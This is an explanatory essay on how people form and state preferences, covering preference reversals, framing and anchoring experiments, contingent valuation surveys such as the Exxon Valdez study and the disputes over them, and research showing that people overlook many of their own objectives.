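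Another of their experiments, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this explanation. When the possible win on the $ bet was larger relative to the win on the P bet, people were more likely to price the $ bet higher, but there was almost no effect on which bet they chose. Changing the possible losses affected their choices but not their prices. One student in the experiment with real money had priced a bet at a little less than half of what he could win, although his chance of winning was only 7 in 36. When the experimenter pointed this out, he replied, "I'm afraid I wasn't thinking of the 7 to 29."

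The amount to win may have so much influence partly because a price and a prize are both in dollars. If so, reversals should be less common when the prizes are not money. Slovic and two colleagues tested this by replacing some cash prizes with things like a dinner for two or a week's free entry to every cinema in town. The rate of reversals fell from 41 percent to 24 percent. That suggests the match between prices and cash prizes is an important cause, but not the only one.

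The effect does not depend on risk either. In another experiment, people considered receiving $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. When they chose between the two, 74 percent took the earlier payment. When they stated the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each, 75 percent put a higher price on the later one.

Asking people to choose between options, instead of asking them for prices, introduces a bias of its own. In one experiment, people considered two road safety programmes. With programme X, 500 people a year would die on the roads, at a cost of $55 million. With programme Y, 570 would die, at a cost of $12 million. Sixty-seven percent of people chose X, which meant spending another $43 million to save 70 lives, or about $614,000 per life.

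Other groups saw the same table with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Someone who wrote that X should cost $40 million, for example, would presumably choose Y if X cost $55 million. By this measure, only 4 percent favoured X.

Slovic argues that choosing encourages people to look for a good reason, and "it saves more lives" is easy to defend. Filling in the missing number forces them to decide how much money a life is worth. Neither form is neutral, so a transport ministry could get public support for whichever programme it wanted by picking the question that favours it.

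### A tax that is unfair both ways

People in the road safety experiment did different tasks using the same facts. A framing effect occurs when the task and the facts stay the same, but describing the facts differently changes people's answers.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave an example in *Choice and Consequence* (1984), based on a discussion with his students about income tax. Many tax systems charge parents less than childless people with the same income. Schelling asked whether this discount should be larger for rich parents than for poor ones. The students thought it clearly should not, because the rich do not need extra help to raise children.

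He then pointed out that a government could take the tax paid by parents as the normal amount and describe the difference as a surcharge on people without children. He asked whether a poor childless couple should pay as large a surcharge as a rich one. The students objected to this just as strongly.

But the discount and the surcharge are the same sum of money. Suppose a poor couple pays $2,000 in tax without children and $1,500 with them, while a rich couple pays $40,000 without children and $39,500 with them. The difference is $500 at both incomes. If the government then lowers the rich parents' tax to $38,500, the difference for rich couples becomes $1,500. The table shows both descriptions of each system.

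| Difference in tax | As a discount for parents | As a surcharge on childless couples |
|---|---|---|
| $500 for poor, $500 for rich | Rich and poor parents get the same help | The poor pay as large a penalty as the rich, which people reject |
| $500 for poor, $1,500 for rich | Rich parents get more help than poor ones, which people reject | The rich pay a larger penalty |

Let D be the extra tax that childless couples pay compared with parents. Rejecting a larger discount for the rich means that D must be no larger for the rich than for the poor. Rejecting an equal surcharge for the poor means that D must be larger for the rich, so no tax system can satisfy both conditions.

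A classroom discussion is weak evidence, but Edward McCaffery and Jonathan Baron later found the same pattern in experiments. People wanted the poor to receive larger bonuses for having children and the rich to pay larger penalties for not having them.

A description arguably carries information. If a government calls something a penalty, it may be signalling disapproval of childless people, and someone could object to the signal as well as to the sum. This could explain why a person dislikes the word "surcharge", but it doesn't settle how much each couple should pay. Many people seem to think poor families should be treated more gently, and to apply that rule to whichever sum the question mentions.

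A survey could instead ask what each of the four couples should pay in total. Without the words "discount" and "surcharge", people might notice a conflict that either description would hide. They would still have to resolve it, and they could not do so from the answers to the original questions.

### Starting from an arbitrary number

The students who priced bets started from the amount they could win, which is relevant to what a bet is worth. Psychologists call a starting number's influence on an answer "anchoring", and it can happen even when the number is irrelevant.

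In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of her social security number into a price, so 34 became $34. She said whether she would buy each product at that price, then stated the most she would pay for it. Depending on her answers, she might actually have to buy one of the products.

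The students knew the digits had nothing to do with what a keyboard is worth. Even so, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest.

The students' prices still made sense relative to each other. Nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. The starting number seems to have raised or lowered all of a student's prices while leaving their order mostly unchanged.

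The researchers found a similar pattern when they paid people to listen to an unpleasant noise. They first asked some people whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. The people who had considered 50 cents later asked for about 50% more than those who had considered 10 cents. Both groups asked for more money to listen for longer.

Checking answers for consistency may not reveal that the question influenced them. A researcher who saw only one student's prices would find that she wanted more money to listen to a longer noise and would pay more for better wine. He might conclude that she knew what these things were worth to her, even though the general level of her prices depended partly on a number he had given her.

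Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in 2012 and found very weak anchoring with ordinary consumer goods and none with lotteries. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with the unpleasant noise. The effect was smaller than in the original and could have been due to chance.

In 2019, however, Sangsuk Yoon, Nathan Fong and Angelika Dimoka combined earlier results with new experiments and concluded that anchoring generally does affect what people say they will pay. They could not explain the conflicting findings by differences in procedure. Arbitrary numbers therefore probably have some influence, but the first experiment is a poor guide to how much. Each fifth of the students contained only about 11 people, so the gap between $16 and $56 is a very imprecise estimate.

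### Is there anything stable underneath?

If Slovic is right that people construct their preferences while they answer, they use whatever strategy suits the task. They might start from a number and adjust it, pick the option that is best on the most important feature, or ignore anything the options have in common.

The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues agree that people use different strategies for different tasks, but think that something stable lies underneath. On their theory, a person's sense of how good a prize is and how likely she is to win it stays the same. What changes is how she combines the two. When she rates how attractive a bet is, she roughly adds them, and when she prices the bet, she multiplies them:

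rating depends on s + u

price depends on s × u

Here s is how likely the win seems to her and u is how much she values the prize, both on a suitable scale. Suppose a safe bet has an s of 9 and a u of 2, and a risky bet has an s of 3 and a u of 7. Adding gives 11 for the safe bet and 10 for the risky one, so she rates the safe bet higher. Multiplying gives 18 and 21, so she puts a higher price on the risky one. Her two rankings disagree even though none of the four numbers has changed.

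Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992), in *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, tested this theory with 36 bets that combined six prizes with six probabilities. Students rated the bets, gave buying and selling prices for them, and judged how strongly they preferred one bet to another. The order of preference changed with the task, but the researchers could explain the results using the same underlying values for every task.

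In a second experiment, 24 students had a financial reason to rank the bets the same way in every task. Two bets would be picked at random, and the student would play whichever one she had rated or priced higher. The reversals persisted, even though a student who rated one bet higher and priced the other higher could end up playing the one she liked less.

Under this theory, if people's basic values are stable, a researcher could recover them by asking about them in several ways and working out which rule each form of question encourages. Mellers, Weber and colleagues (1995), in *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, extended the approach beyond gambles to choosing and rating apartments. They argue that with the right model, the values are stable and have meaning beyond the task used to measure them.

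But knowing a person's basic values isn't enough to tell which option she prefers. In the example above, a researcher could know all four numbers exactly and still have to decide whether to add or multiply them. The rule a person uses to combine them can also depend on details unrelated to the bet itself. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that including bets with zero and negative outcomes changed how people ranked the others by attractiveness, apparently because more people began to multiply.

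It is also unclear how far the results extend. Everyone knows that $17.50 is better than $9.70, and has some idea of what a good chance is. People may well have stable feelings about money and odds but much less stable ones about a wetland or a year of life in poor health. Slovic's examples of constructed preferences mostly involve less familiar outcomes like these, so he and Mellers could both be right about the cases they know best.

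People may also lack a common scale for comparing everything they value. Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that, if so, Arrow's impossibility theorem severely limits how rational an individual's decisions can be. The theorem, which comes from voting theory, shows that when there are three or more options, no method of combining several voters' rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. A person choosing a home may face a similar problem if the homes rank differently on price, space and distance from her parents. She could have a stable ranking on each of these and still have no overall ranking for a survey to find.

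## What happens when people are asked to put a price on an outcome?

Contingent valuation surveys ask people to put a price on changes that nobody can buy, such as a cleaner river or a safer coast. This is harder than choosing between homes, which people can at least visit first. Economists use the answers to estimate what the change is worth to a whole population.

Most of the controversy concerns passive use value, which is what a place is worth to people who never go there. A woman in Ohio may be glad that there are sea otters in Alaska without ever planning to see one. She spends nothing on them, so an economist can't infer from her spending what they are worth to her. If nobody asks her, a court will probably count her loss as zero when the otters die.

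Asking people to put a price on an outcome can produce a very different figure from other methods. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, one group of economists put the loss from missed recreation in the area at $4 million, while a contingent valuation survey put the public's loss at about $3 billion. Richard Carson, an economist who worked on the survey, compares the two figures in *Contingent Valuation* (2012). Regulators also use the method. *The Role of Stated Preference Valuation Methods in Understanding Choices* (Hanley and Czajkowski, 2019) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency included estimates of value to non-users in 13 of its 16 assessments of water quality rules between 1982 and 2009.

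### From an oil spill to a total

The Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. The State of Alaska planned to sue for the lost passive use value and paid for a survey to measure it. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes how the team spent 18 months developing the questionnaire, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys.

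They drew a random sample of about 1,600 homes across the United States and interviewed 1,043 people face to face, a response rate of 75 percent. Interviewers spent nearly half of the 40-minute interview explaining the spill and a plan to prevent another one. They showed maps and photographs, and told people that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds but threatened no species with extinction. They left out pictures of oiled birds, which might have raised the amounts people said they would pay.

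Under the plan, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years to help prevent accidents and stop any oil from spreading. Oil companies would pay a special tax towards the cost, and each household would pay a one-time federal tax. The interviewer mentioned some reasons people had given for voting against the plan, so that respondents wouldn't feel awkward about voting no, and then asked how they would vote if it cost their household a particular amount.

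The researchers randomly divided the sample into four groups and quoted each a different amount. The table counts people who were not sure as voting against.

| Cost to the household | For | Against or not sure |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 33% |
| $30 | 52% | 48% |
| $60 | 51% | 49% |
| $120 | 34% | 66% |

If a person votes for the plan at $60, it is worth at least $60 to them, but it could be worth $61 or $600. To narrow the range, the researchers asked a second question, raising the price to $120 for people who had accepted $60 and lowering it to $30 for those who had refused. If someone accepts $60 and refuses $120, the most they would pay is somewhere between those two prices.

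The researchers fitted a curve to these ranges and estimated the median willingness to pay, the amount that half of households would pay and half would not, at $30.30. They then multiplied it by the number of English-speaking households:

$30.30 × 90,838,000 = about $2.75 billion

The original study reported this as $2.8 billion.

But the total that a population would pay is the number of households multiplied by the mean, not the median. Suppose three households would pay $0, $30 and $240. Together they would pay $270, but three times the median is $90. Carson and his colleagues knew this and chose the median partly because it gave a lower figure and partly because it depends less on the shape of the curve.

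They could also calculate the lowest mean consistent with the answers. To do this, they assumed that everyone in a range would pay only the bottom of it. About 28.6 percent of people fell between $0 and $5, 2.9 percent between $5 and $10, and so on up to the 8.8 percent who would pay more than $250:

0.286 × $0 + 0.029 × $5 + 0.150 × $10 + 0.157 × $30 + 0.157 × $60 + 0.132 × $120 + 0.088 × $250 = about $53.60

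That brings the total to $4.87 billion. About 40 percent of it comes from the small group at the top, and the survey didn't measure how much more than $250 those people would pay. Using a curve to estimate this gives a mean of $79.20 and a total of $7.19 billion. So the same interviews can produce totals from $2.8 billion to $7.2 billion, depending on how the economist analyzes them.

The second question caused another problem. When $60 was the first price people heard, 51 percent accepted it, but when they heard $30 and then $60, only 26 percent accepted both. Carson and colleagues suggest that people who had just agreed to $30 suspected the government would waste the extra money. That is plausible, but it means people's answers to a price depended on the price they had heard just before, even in one of the most careful surveys anyone had run.

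Many people also answered with a different plan in mind from the one described to them. About half expected the next spill to do more or less damage than the interviewer had described, or none. A third thought the ships would prevent only some of the damage or would not help at all. Almost a fifth objected, without being asked, that Exxon or the oil companies should pay. When the researchers adjusted for these responses, the median rose to $48. This suggests that the misunderstandings had lowered the median, but the researchers had to assume that a person who doubted the ships would, without those doubts, have answered like an otherwise similar person who trusted them.

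The state and federal governments settled with Exxon for $1 billion in damages and restitution. Exxon also spent over $2 billion responding to the spill and restoring the area.

### Conditions for use in court

Exxon sponsored its own research on contingent valuation, and the conference where it was presented concluded that the method was unreliable. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for assessing the damage from oil spills, then asked for advice from a panel of experts chaired by two winners of the Nobel prize in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow.

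The panel was worried that people would name large sums without thinking about what else they could do with the money. A household might say it would pay $50 to prevent one oil spill. But there are many possible spills, polluted wells and hazy skylines, and if the household offered $50 for each of them it could soon promise away its income. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (1993), Arrow, Solow and their colleagues therefore set out a long list of conditions. The main ones were:

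- Interview a random sample of the population, preferably face to face, and keep refusals low.
- Ask people to vote on a plan at a stated cost, because an open question such as "How much would you pay?" invites people to make a point with a big number.
- Ask what people would pay to prevent damage, not what they would accept as compensation for it.
- Describe the plan accurately, and test the effect of any photographs beforehand.
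- Remind people, just before they vote, of similar places that remain undamaged and of other things they could spend the money on.
- Let people decline to vote, and ask everyone the reasons for their answer.
- Wherever two designs seem equally good, pick the one likely to produce the lower figure.

The panel put the burden of proof on the survey's designers. It would call the findings unreliable if many people refused to take part, or if respondents did not understand the task or believe what they were told about recovery. It would also do so if their votes seemed unrelated to the plan's cost and value, or if the amounts did not vary enough with the size of the damage.

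The panel thought surveys that met these conditions could produce estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". Both sides had wanted a broader conclusion. The panel expected hypothetical questions to produce overestimates, and it left judges and juries to decide how far a careful design had corrected for this.

The Exxon Valdez survey had already followed most of these recommendations, but it had not tested whether separate groups would offer more for a larger good, and this test became the centre of the dispute.

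### More birds for the same money

Migrating birds sometimes mistake uncovered ponds of waste oil for water, land on them and drown. In 1992 William Desvousges and his colleagues asked visitors to a shopping mall how much they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another read 20,000, and a third read 200,000. The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88.

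Taken literally, the first 2,000 birds are worth $80, or 4 cents each, and the other 198,000 are worth $8 in total, or a small fraction of a cent each. Economists call this scope insensitivity. They expect people to pay less for each extra unit of a good, since a tenth coat is less useful than a first, but it is hard to see why someone would care this much about the first 2,000 birds and almost not at all about the rest.

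In the 1980s, Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch found that people in Toronto offered barely more to clean polluted lakes across the whole of Ontario than in a single region. In other studies, residents of four western states offered 28 percent more to protect 57 wilderness areas than one, and people in Britain offered 29 percent more for a road safety programme that prevented three times as many injuries.

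Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argue in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* that these amounts express feelings rather than prices. When people read about the ponds, they picture one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and they use the dollar scale they are given to express how much the picture upsets them. They picture the same bird whether 2,000 or 200,000 die, so they state the same amount.

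Kahneman and Ilana Ritov tested whether dollar answers behave like other expressions of feeling by presenting 37 public issues to 1,441 visitors at a science museum in San Francisco. One group said how much they would pay towards a solution. The other three rated how important the problem was, how strongly they supported the solution, or how satisfying it would be to contribute. All four groups ranked the issues in much the same order. The ranking by money correlated with the other three at between 0.76 and 0.84, which is high given that its own estimated reliability was only 0.87.

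These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Someone with sensible preferences would also pay more to solve problems she considered more important, so the rankings should agree under either theory. The theories differ over quantity. If a person has an economic preference, doubling the number of animals saved should add more to what she would pay when she loves the animal than when she barely cares about it. If she would pay $20 to save some dolphins and $2 to save as many snails, doubling the numbers might add as much as $20 for the dolphins but at most $2 for the snails.

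Kahneman and Ritov told people that the populations of some species had fallen by various percentages. People named larger amounts when the fall was steeper, but the increase was about the same number of dollars for popular species as for unpopular ones. They seemed to treat the size of the loss as one more reason for concern, instead of multiplying it by how much they cared about each animal. This is hard to explain if they were working out the value of what they would get.

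### What counts as passing

Defenders of contingent valuation have a good objection to the bird study. The study also told people that the nets would save "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the bird population, so a respondent who cares about the survival of the species rather than each bird could reasonably see all three losses as negligible. Carson thinks many professional ecologists would have answered the same way. When Michael Hanemann repeated the study in the same sort of place but compared 1 percent of the population with 10 percent, people offered considerably more for the larger share.

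Carson had also reviewed the literature in 1997 and found 30 tests in which separate groups of people offered more for a larger good. In one study of deposits of the pesticide DDT off Los Angeles and another of a wilderness area in Australia, people offered almost twice as much for the larger good, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Carson therefore rejects the claim that scope insensitivity is unavoidable.

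Kahneman and colleagues dispute the Los Angeles result. The smaller programme would help two obscure species of fish, and the larger one would also help bald eagles and peregrine falcons. People might have offered more for the larger programme just because they liked eagles more than white croakers. To find out whether people were adding up the benefits, the researchers would also have needed a group that valued the birds alone.

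A more general problem with counting passes is that a study passes if people offer more for the larger good and the difference is statistically significant, even if it is small. With enough respondents, a rise from $80 to $88 would pass. In one survey on chlorinated drinking water, people would pay $3.78 to remove one risk and $15.23 to remove a risk 600 times as large. They offered more to remove the larger risk, but an official deciding how much to spend per life saved would reach very different answers depending on which version of the question he used.

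John Whitehead, an economist who defends the method, proposed measuring the response with an elasticity, the percentage increase in willingness to pay divided by the percentage increase in the amount of the good. In the British road safety study, willingness to pay rose 29 percent when the number of injuries prevented rose 200 percent, an elasticity of about 0.15. An elasticity is more informative than a pass or a fail, but it doesn't show how large the response should be, so critics proposed a stricter test.

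### Do the parts add up to the whole?

Suppose a woman would pay $50 to clean up one lake. Once it is clean, and she has paid, she would pay another $20 to clean up a second. She should then be willing to pay $70 to clean up both at once. In general, for two goods A and B:

willingness to pay for A and B = willingness to pay for A + willingness to pay for B once she has A

This is the adding-up test. It allows the second lake to be worth less than the first, so a defender can't explain a failure by saying that people care less about each additional lake. The second lake's value has to come from someone who imagines that she already has the first and has paid for it. If she would pay $45 for the second lake on its own, adding that to the $50 for the first would wrongly suggest that her $70 for both was inconsistent.

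One common procedure produces large inconsistencies. Researchers first ask people what they would pay for a broad category, then ask them to divide that money among smaller and smaller parts of the category. In a 1993 study, people valued protection from oil spills off Alaska at $85 when they considered it on its own. When the researchers started from environmental protection in general and worked down, its share was 29 cents. Carson points out that a good should be worth less to someone who has already bought many similar ones, but this seems very unlikely to explain a drop from $85 to 29 cents, because the amounts are such a small part of most people's income.

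The longest dispute about adding up began with a survey that David Chapman and his colleagues published in 2009 on pollution in a river and a lake in Oklahoma. The survey had passed an ordinary scope test. Desvousges and two other economists, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train, ran it again with extra versions to get values for the whole cleanup and for each of four successive parts. In 2015 they reported that the values of the parts added up to about three times the value of the whole.

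*Shots fired at the end of a debate on contingent valuation* (2025), an economics blog post, quotes the exchange that followed in 2020. Whitehead argued that the questions did not match the theory of the test. He also found the data too erratic for precise estimates. In places, more people voted for the programme as its cost rose, and many still voted for it at the highest cost. When he analysed the data in other ways, he concluded that the survey passed the test.

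Desvousges, Mathews and Train replied that Whitehead had made mistakes in his calculations, and that the survey failed under every theoretically valid model of this kind that he had used. One mistake was to add up the medians for the parts, which may not equal the median for the whole. Suppose one person would pay $30 for the first part of a cleanup and nothing for the second, another would pay nothing for the first and $30 for the second, and a third would pay nothing for either. The median for each part is $0, but two of the three would pay $30 for both together, so the median for the whole is $30. The means do add up, at $10 for each part and $20 for the whole.

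The three economists then examined 15 data sets from Whitehead's own papers. In 12 of them, support rose at some point as the cost went up, and all 15 had long stretches where a higher cost made little difference. The economists argued that if these problems made their study unreliable, much of the literature was unreliable too. This is a strong reply to Whitehead's complaint about data quality, but it doesn't answer his objection that the questions failed to match the theory. Noisy data also cannot show that people's values would add up if measured better.

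Even good questions would demand a lot of imagination. Someone who has never thought about the river has to suppose that the government has already completed part of the cleanup, that she has paid for it, and that she is now considering the next part. Carson adds that people fail adding-up tests with ordinary goods too. In one experiment, students' values for coffee and pizza did not add up, although they bought both regularly. That makes the failure less embarrassing for survey researchers, but it doesn't make the totals more reliable. A pizzeria doesn't need its customers' values to add up, because each customer pays the price on the menu, but a court that uses a survey to set damages has only the survey to rely on.

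### When the bill is real

People may also say they would pay more than they actually would. This is called hypothetical bias, and researchers can measure it only when they can collect real money. Arrow and colleagues describe a Norwegian study in which people said what they would pay to join an environmental organisation. When the researchers gave some of them the chance to join, they paid significantly less. In a Montana study, one group said whether they would give money to keep enough water in two rivers for rare fish, and another group could actually give it. Far more people said they would give than gave. But those who gave real money gave about as much as the others had said they would, so people mainly overstated their willingness to give at all, rather than the amount.

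Reviews that combine many such experiments disagree about the size of the bias. In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average. In 2005, James Murphy and his colleagues reviewed 28 studies and found that the ratio of hypothetical to real payments had a mean of 2.6 but a median of only 1.35.

The mean and median differ because a few results are extreme. Suppose five experiments find ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.5 and 8. The median is 1.35, but the mean is 2.61, because the last ratio is larger than the other four combined. Ratios this high arise easily when people pay very little. If they promise $4 and give 50 cents, the ratio is 8, although the difference is only $3.50. Low ratios can't offset such high ones, because the ratio can't fall below zero however much people understate what they would pay.

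In 2020, Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt combined 77 studies of consumer goods and found a smaller bias, estimating that hypothetical amounts were about 21 percent too high. Consumer goods are familiar, so the lower estimate doesn't mean that people have become more honest since 2001. A person who has bought chocolate before has some idea of what she would pay for it, but it is harder for her to put a price on a stretch of coast that she will never visit.

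These figures are therefore a poor basis for correcting survey answers. If people say they would pay $40, dividing by the median ratio of 1.35 gives about $30, while dividing by the mean of 2.6 gives about $15. Neither ratio comes from a survey like the one on the Exxon Valdez. The NOAA panel concluded that no mechanical correction seemed possible.

Carson doubts that the experiments are relevant. In many of them, researchers repeatedly told participants that their answers would have no effect on anything, while respondents to a good contingent valuation survey learn that the government may act on the results and make everyone pay. He prefers to check survey estimates against other evidence. In 1996 he and three colleagues collected 616 comparisons between contingent valuation estimates and estimates based on behaviour, such as how far people travel to go fishing or how much more they pay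 for a house near a park. On average, the survey estimates were 11 percent lower.

This is good evidence for fishing trips and parks, because people have direct experience of them and choose how much to spend on them. It is much weaker evidence for passive use value, where there is no behaviour to compare the survey answers with. Carson also noticed that published ratios tended to be either close to 1 or very large, and suggested that economists who expected either result could find studies to cite. Votes in real referendums are a closer match to the survey questions. In the few American cases where researchers put nearly the same question in a survey, the results matched the vote well, though the voters had usually heard a campaign, unlike the survey respondents.

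### Paying to prevent a loss, or being paid for it

The Exxon Valdez survey asked people what they would pay to prevent another spill. Because the public already owned the coast and the oil had already damaged it, the right measure of the loss was the least that people would accept as compensation. The researchers asked about payment instead because people find it hard to imagine selling their share of a coastline. The panel also recommended asking about payment, because it expected people to demand unrealistically high compensation.

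One might expect the two amounts to be nearly the same. For a good that people can easily replace, they should be. But suppose a woman earns $40,000 a year and lives beside a lake whose quality she rates at 10. A factory will reduce this to 8. Suppose too that her well-being equals her income multiplied by the quality of the lake. The most she would pay to stop the factory is the amount that leaves her exactly as well off as if it had gone ahead:

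(40,000 − payment) × 10 = 40,000 × 8, so the payment is $8,000.

The least she would accept to put up with the factory is the amount that leaves her as well off as she is now:

(40,000 + compensation) × 8 = 40,000 × 10, so the compensation is $10,000.

The amounts differ by a quarter even though she is perfectly consistent. Hanemann showed in 1991 that the gap grows as the good becomes harder to replace with things money can buy. If nothing money can buy could replace the lake, no sum would make up for losing it, but she still couldn't pay more than she has.

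Psychologists explain the gap differently. In Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 theory, people judge changes from where they stand now, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Giving up the lake is a loss that compensation must outweigh. Under this theory, the gap would remain even with an identical lake next door.

The gap is often much larger than in the example. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that people demanded, on average, about seven times as much as they would pay. In 2014, Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt put the typical ratio at a little over three. Horowitz and McConnell found similar gaps with real and hypothetical payments, so surveys don't seem to be the cause. But anyone who runs a survey still has to choose one measure. If a ratio of three applied to the Exxon Valdez, $2.8 billion would become more than $8 billion because of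 who legally owned the coast, not because people cared more about its wildlife.

### Is some number better than none?

In his 2012 article *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, the economist Jerry Hausman argued for abandoning the method. He thought two decades of research had failed to solve three problems: people say they would pay more than they actually do, they demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and their answers depend too little on how much they would get. He believed respondents largely made up their answers during the survey. He thought a government would do better to rely on informed experts and elected representatives, and to give contingent valuation no weight.

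Carson replied in the same issue of the journal that researchers had either dealt with these problems or found them in real markets too. He attributed the worst results to cheap surveys and purely hypothetical questions. He argued that without a number, governments would treat passive use as worth nothing, which is almost certainly wrong.

Both men had a stake in the dispute, since Hausman had edited the book of papers from Exxon's conference and Carson had led the economic work on the government's case against the company. Both also oversimplified the alternative. A legislature can set a penalty for spills, or a court can order a polluter to restore the coast, without putting a price on the coast or treating it as worthless. But someone still has to decide how large the penalty should be or how much restoration is enough, and experts who decide this have no direct way of knowing how much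 the public cares.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the US government paid for another large survey. Richard Bishop and his colleagues reported in 2017 that the average household would pay at least $153 to prevent similar damage, or $17.2 billion in total. Households that read a shorter list of damage offered $136 on average. The survey therefore passed a scope test, though it is unclear whether the $17 difference was large enough. By then BP had agreed to pay up to $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources. Also in 2017, Train and Daniel McFadden published a volume criticizing the method.

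By 2025, some of the most detailed evidence of contingent valuation's weaknesses was coming from people who use the method. In *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) collected 120 datasets from 51 articles in which people accepted or refused a single price, the question format most practitioners recommend. From one price to the next one up, support rose instead of falling in 22 percent of cases. On average, 23 percent of people still said yes at or near the top price, so the surveys could not show how much those people would have paid.

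They then estimated willingness to pay from each set of data in six ways. With tidy textbook figures, all six gave between $18 and $21. With the real data, a method that counts only the lowest amount consistent with each answer averaged 332, while two methods that extend the curve beyond the prices people had seen averaged more than 1,000. Another common method averaged less than 332, and 18 percent of its estimates were negative, as if people wanted to be paid to accept an improvement. The surveys used different currencies, so these averages are useful only for comparing the methods.

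Small samples explain part of this. Surveys in the collection averaged only 71 people per price, and the estimates were more precise when the data were better. Whitehead and colleagues recommend analysing the same answers in several ways to see whether the conclusion holds. That would help a judge see how much of a total came from the respondents and how much from the economist's choice of curve, but not whether a respondent who voted yes was thinking of 200,000 birds or one.

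## Can people list what matters to them?

Interviewers in the Exxon Valdez survey spent much of their time telling people what they would be paying for. Many questions about values instead ask respondents to come up with the list themselves, as when a doctor asks a patient what matters to her about her treatment, or a careers adviser asks a student what she wants from a job. Even someone with firm values can mislead the asker by forgetting to mention some of them.

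In a 1772 letter advising the scientist Joseph Priestley, Benjamin Franklin wrote that hard decisions are hard mainly because the reasons for and against "are not present to the mind at the same time." Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, quote the letter and measure how much people overlook. They define an objective as anything a person wants to achieve by a decision. Someone's objectives for a summer holiday might be to see a new part of the country, spend time outdoors and keep the cost down.

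### Half of the objectives are missing

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Each person writes down all the objectives that matter to her in a real decision.
2. She reads a master list of about 30 possible objectives and ticks every one that is relevant to her.
3. She matches the objectives she wrote to the ones she ticked. One general objective of hers may match several on the master list.
4. She ranks or rates the importance of the objectives she ticked.

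Any ticked objective that matches nothing she wrote is one she recognised only when she saw it.

In the first study, business students from eight universities imagined they were still choosing where to take their MBA, a decision they had all made recently. The master list had 28 objectives, including the school's location and the choice of optional courses. Of the 84 students, 62 completed the task correctly. On average they wrote down 7.4 objectives and ticked 13.6 on the master list. Only 6.0 of the ticked objectives matched something they had written, and they recognised the other 7.6 from the list. Ten percent of the students had not written down the objective they ranked first, and 71 percent had left out at least one of their own top five.

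Students missed an average of 1.4 of their top five objectives, which is less bad than the 71 percent figure suggests. If importance had made no difference to what came to mind, they would have missed about 2.8, because they had missed 56 percent of all the objectives they ticked. So they were more likely to think of the objectives that mattered most to them, but not reliably enough for anyone to treat their lists as complete.

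Laziness could explain the short lists. Bond and colleagues argue that if it did, the students who wrote the fewest objectives should have recognised the most, but they found no such pattern. This test is weak because a lazy student might also tick few objectives. Bond and colleagues ran two more studies, and in the last one they gave people much more time to write their lists.

| Decision | People | Ticked as relevant | Matched to own list | Recognised only on master list |
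|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA, full-time students | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| MBA, weekend students | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The researchers worried that people might overrate objectives they had thought of themselves, perhaps to look competent. So in the second study, the students circled their ten most important objectives immediately but ranked them by email a week later, when they were less likely to remember which were their own. Thirty-five percent had not listed the objective they ranked first, and 79 percent had not listed at least one of their top five.

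The students in the third study were still choosing a summer internship. They had a week to think about their objectives, a reminder partway through, and encouragement to consult other people. They still thought of only 46 percent of the objectives they later ticked, compared with 44 and 46 percent in the other studies. People can therefore miss about half of their objectives even after thinking about an important decision for a week. The study had no comparison group without the extra week, so it doesn't rule out that the extra time helped.

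Bond and colleagues also describe a case from Keeney's work as an adviser. In 1995 he helped define the objectives of Seagate Software, a new company that the disc-drive maker Seagate was building from about a dozen firms it had bought. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asking about customers, shareholders and their own hopes, and later sent each a written list to correct. Their combined answers contained 39 specific objectives. The average executive had mentioned 14 of them, or 36 percent, and only one had mentioned more than half.

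The managers agreed as a group that the combined list of 39 objectives represented what the company wanted, but nobody recorded which ones each executive would have ticked alone. Some objectives may also have seemed too obvious to mention. Only seven of the 12 executives brought up significant profits, and it is hard to believe that the other five had forgotten about them. Someone who takes a list literally will miss an objective whether the person forgot it or thought it too obvious to mention.

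### Reminder or suggestion?

A master list can remind a student of something she already cared about, such as living near her family. It can also suggest something new. She reads "alumni support", thinks it sounds useful and ticks it. If people construct their preferences while they answer, she may not have had this objective before she read the list. Ticking it also doesn't require her to give up another objective.

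Bond and colleagues reply that anonymity gave the students little reason to pad their lists, and that students would not have rated padding as important. In the internship study, students rated their objectives from 1 to 9 about five days after ticking them. Objectives they had thought of themselves averaged 7.4, and those they had only recognised averaged 6.8.

The researchers added two other objectives for comparison. Improving communication skills was on the master list, but only five students had ticked it, and it averaged 4.7. Mentoring other employees, which no student had mentioned, averaged 2.9.

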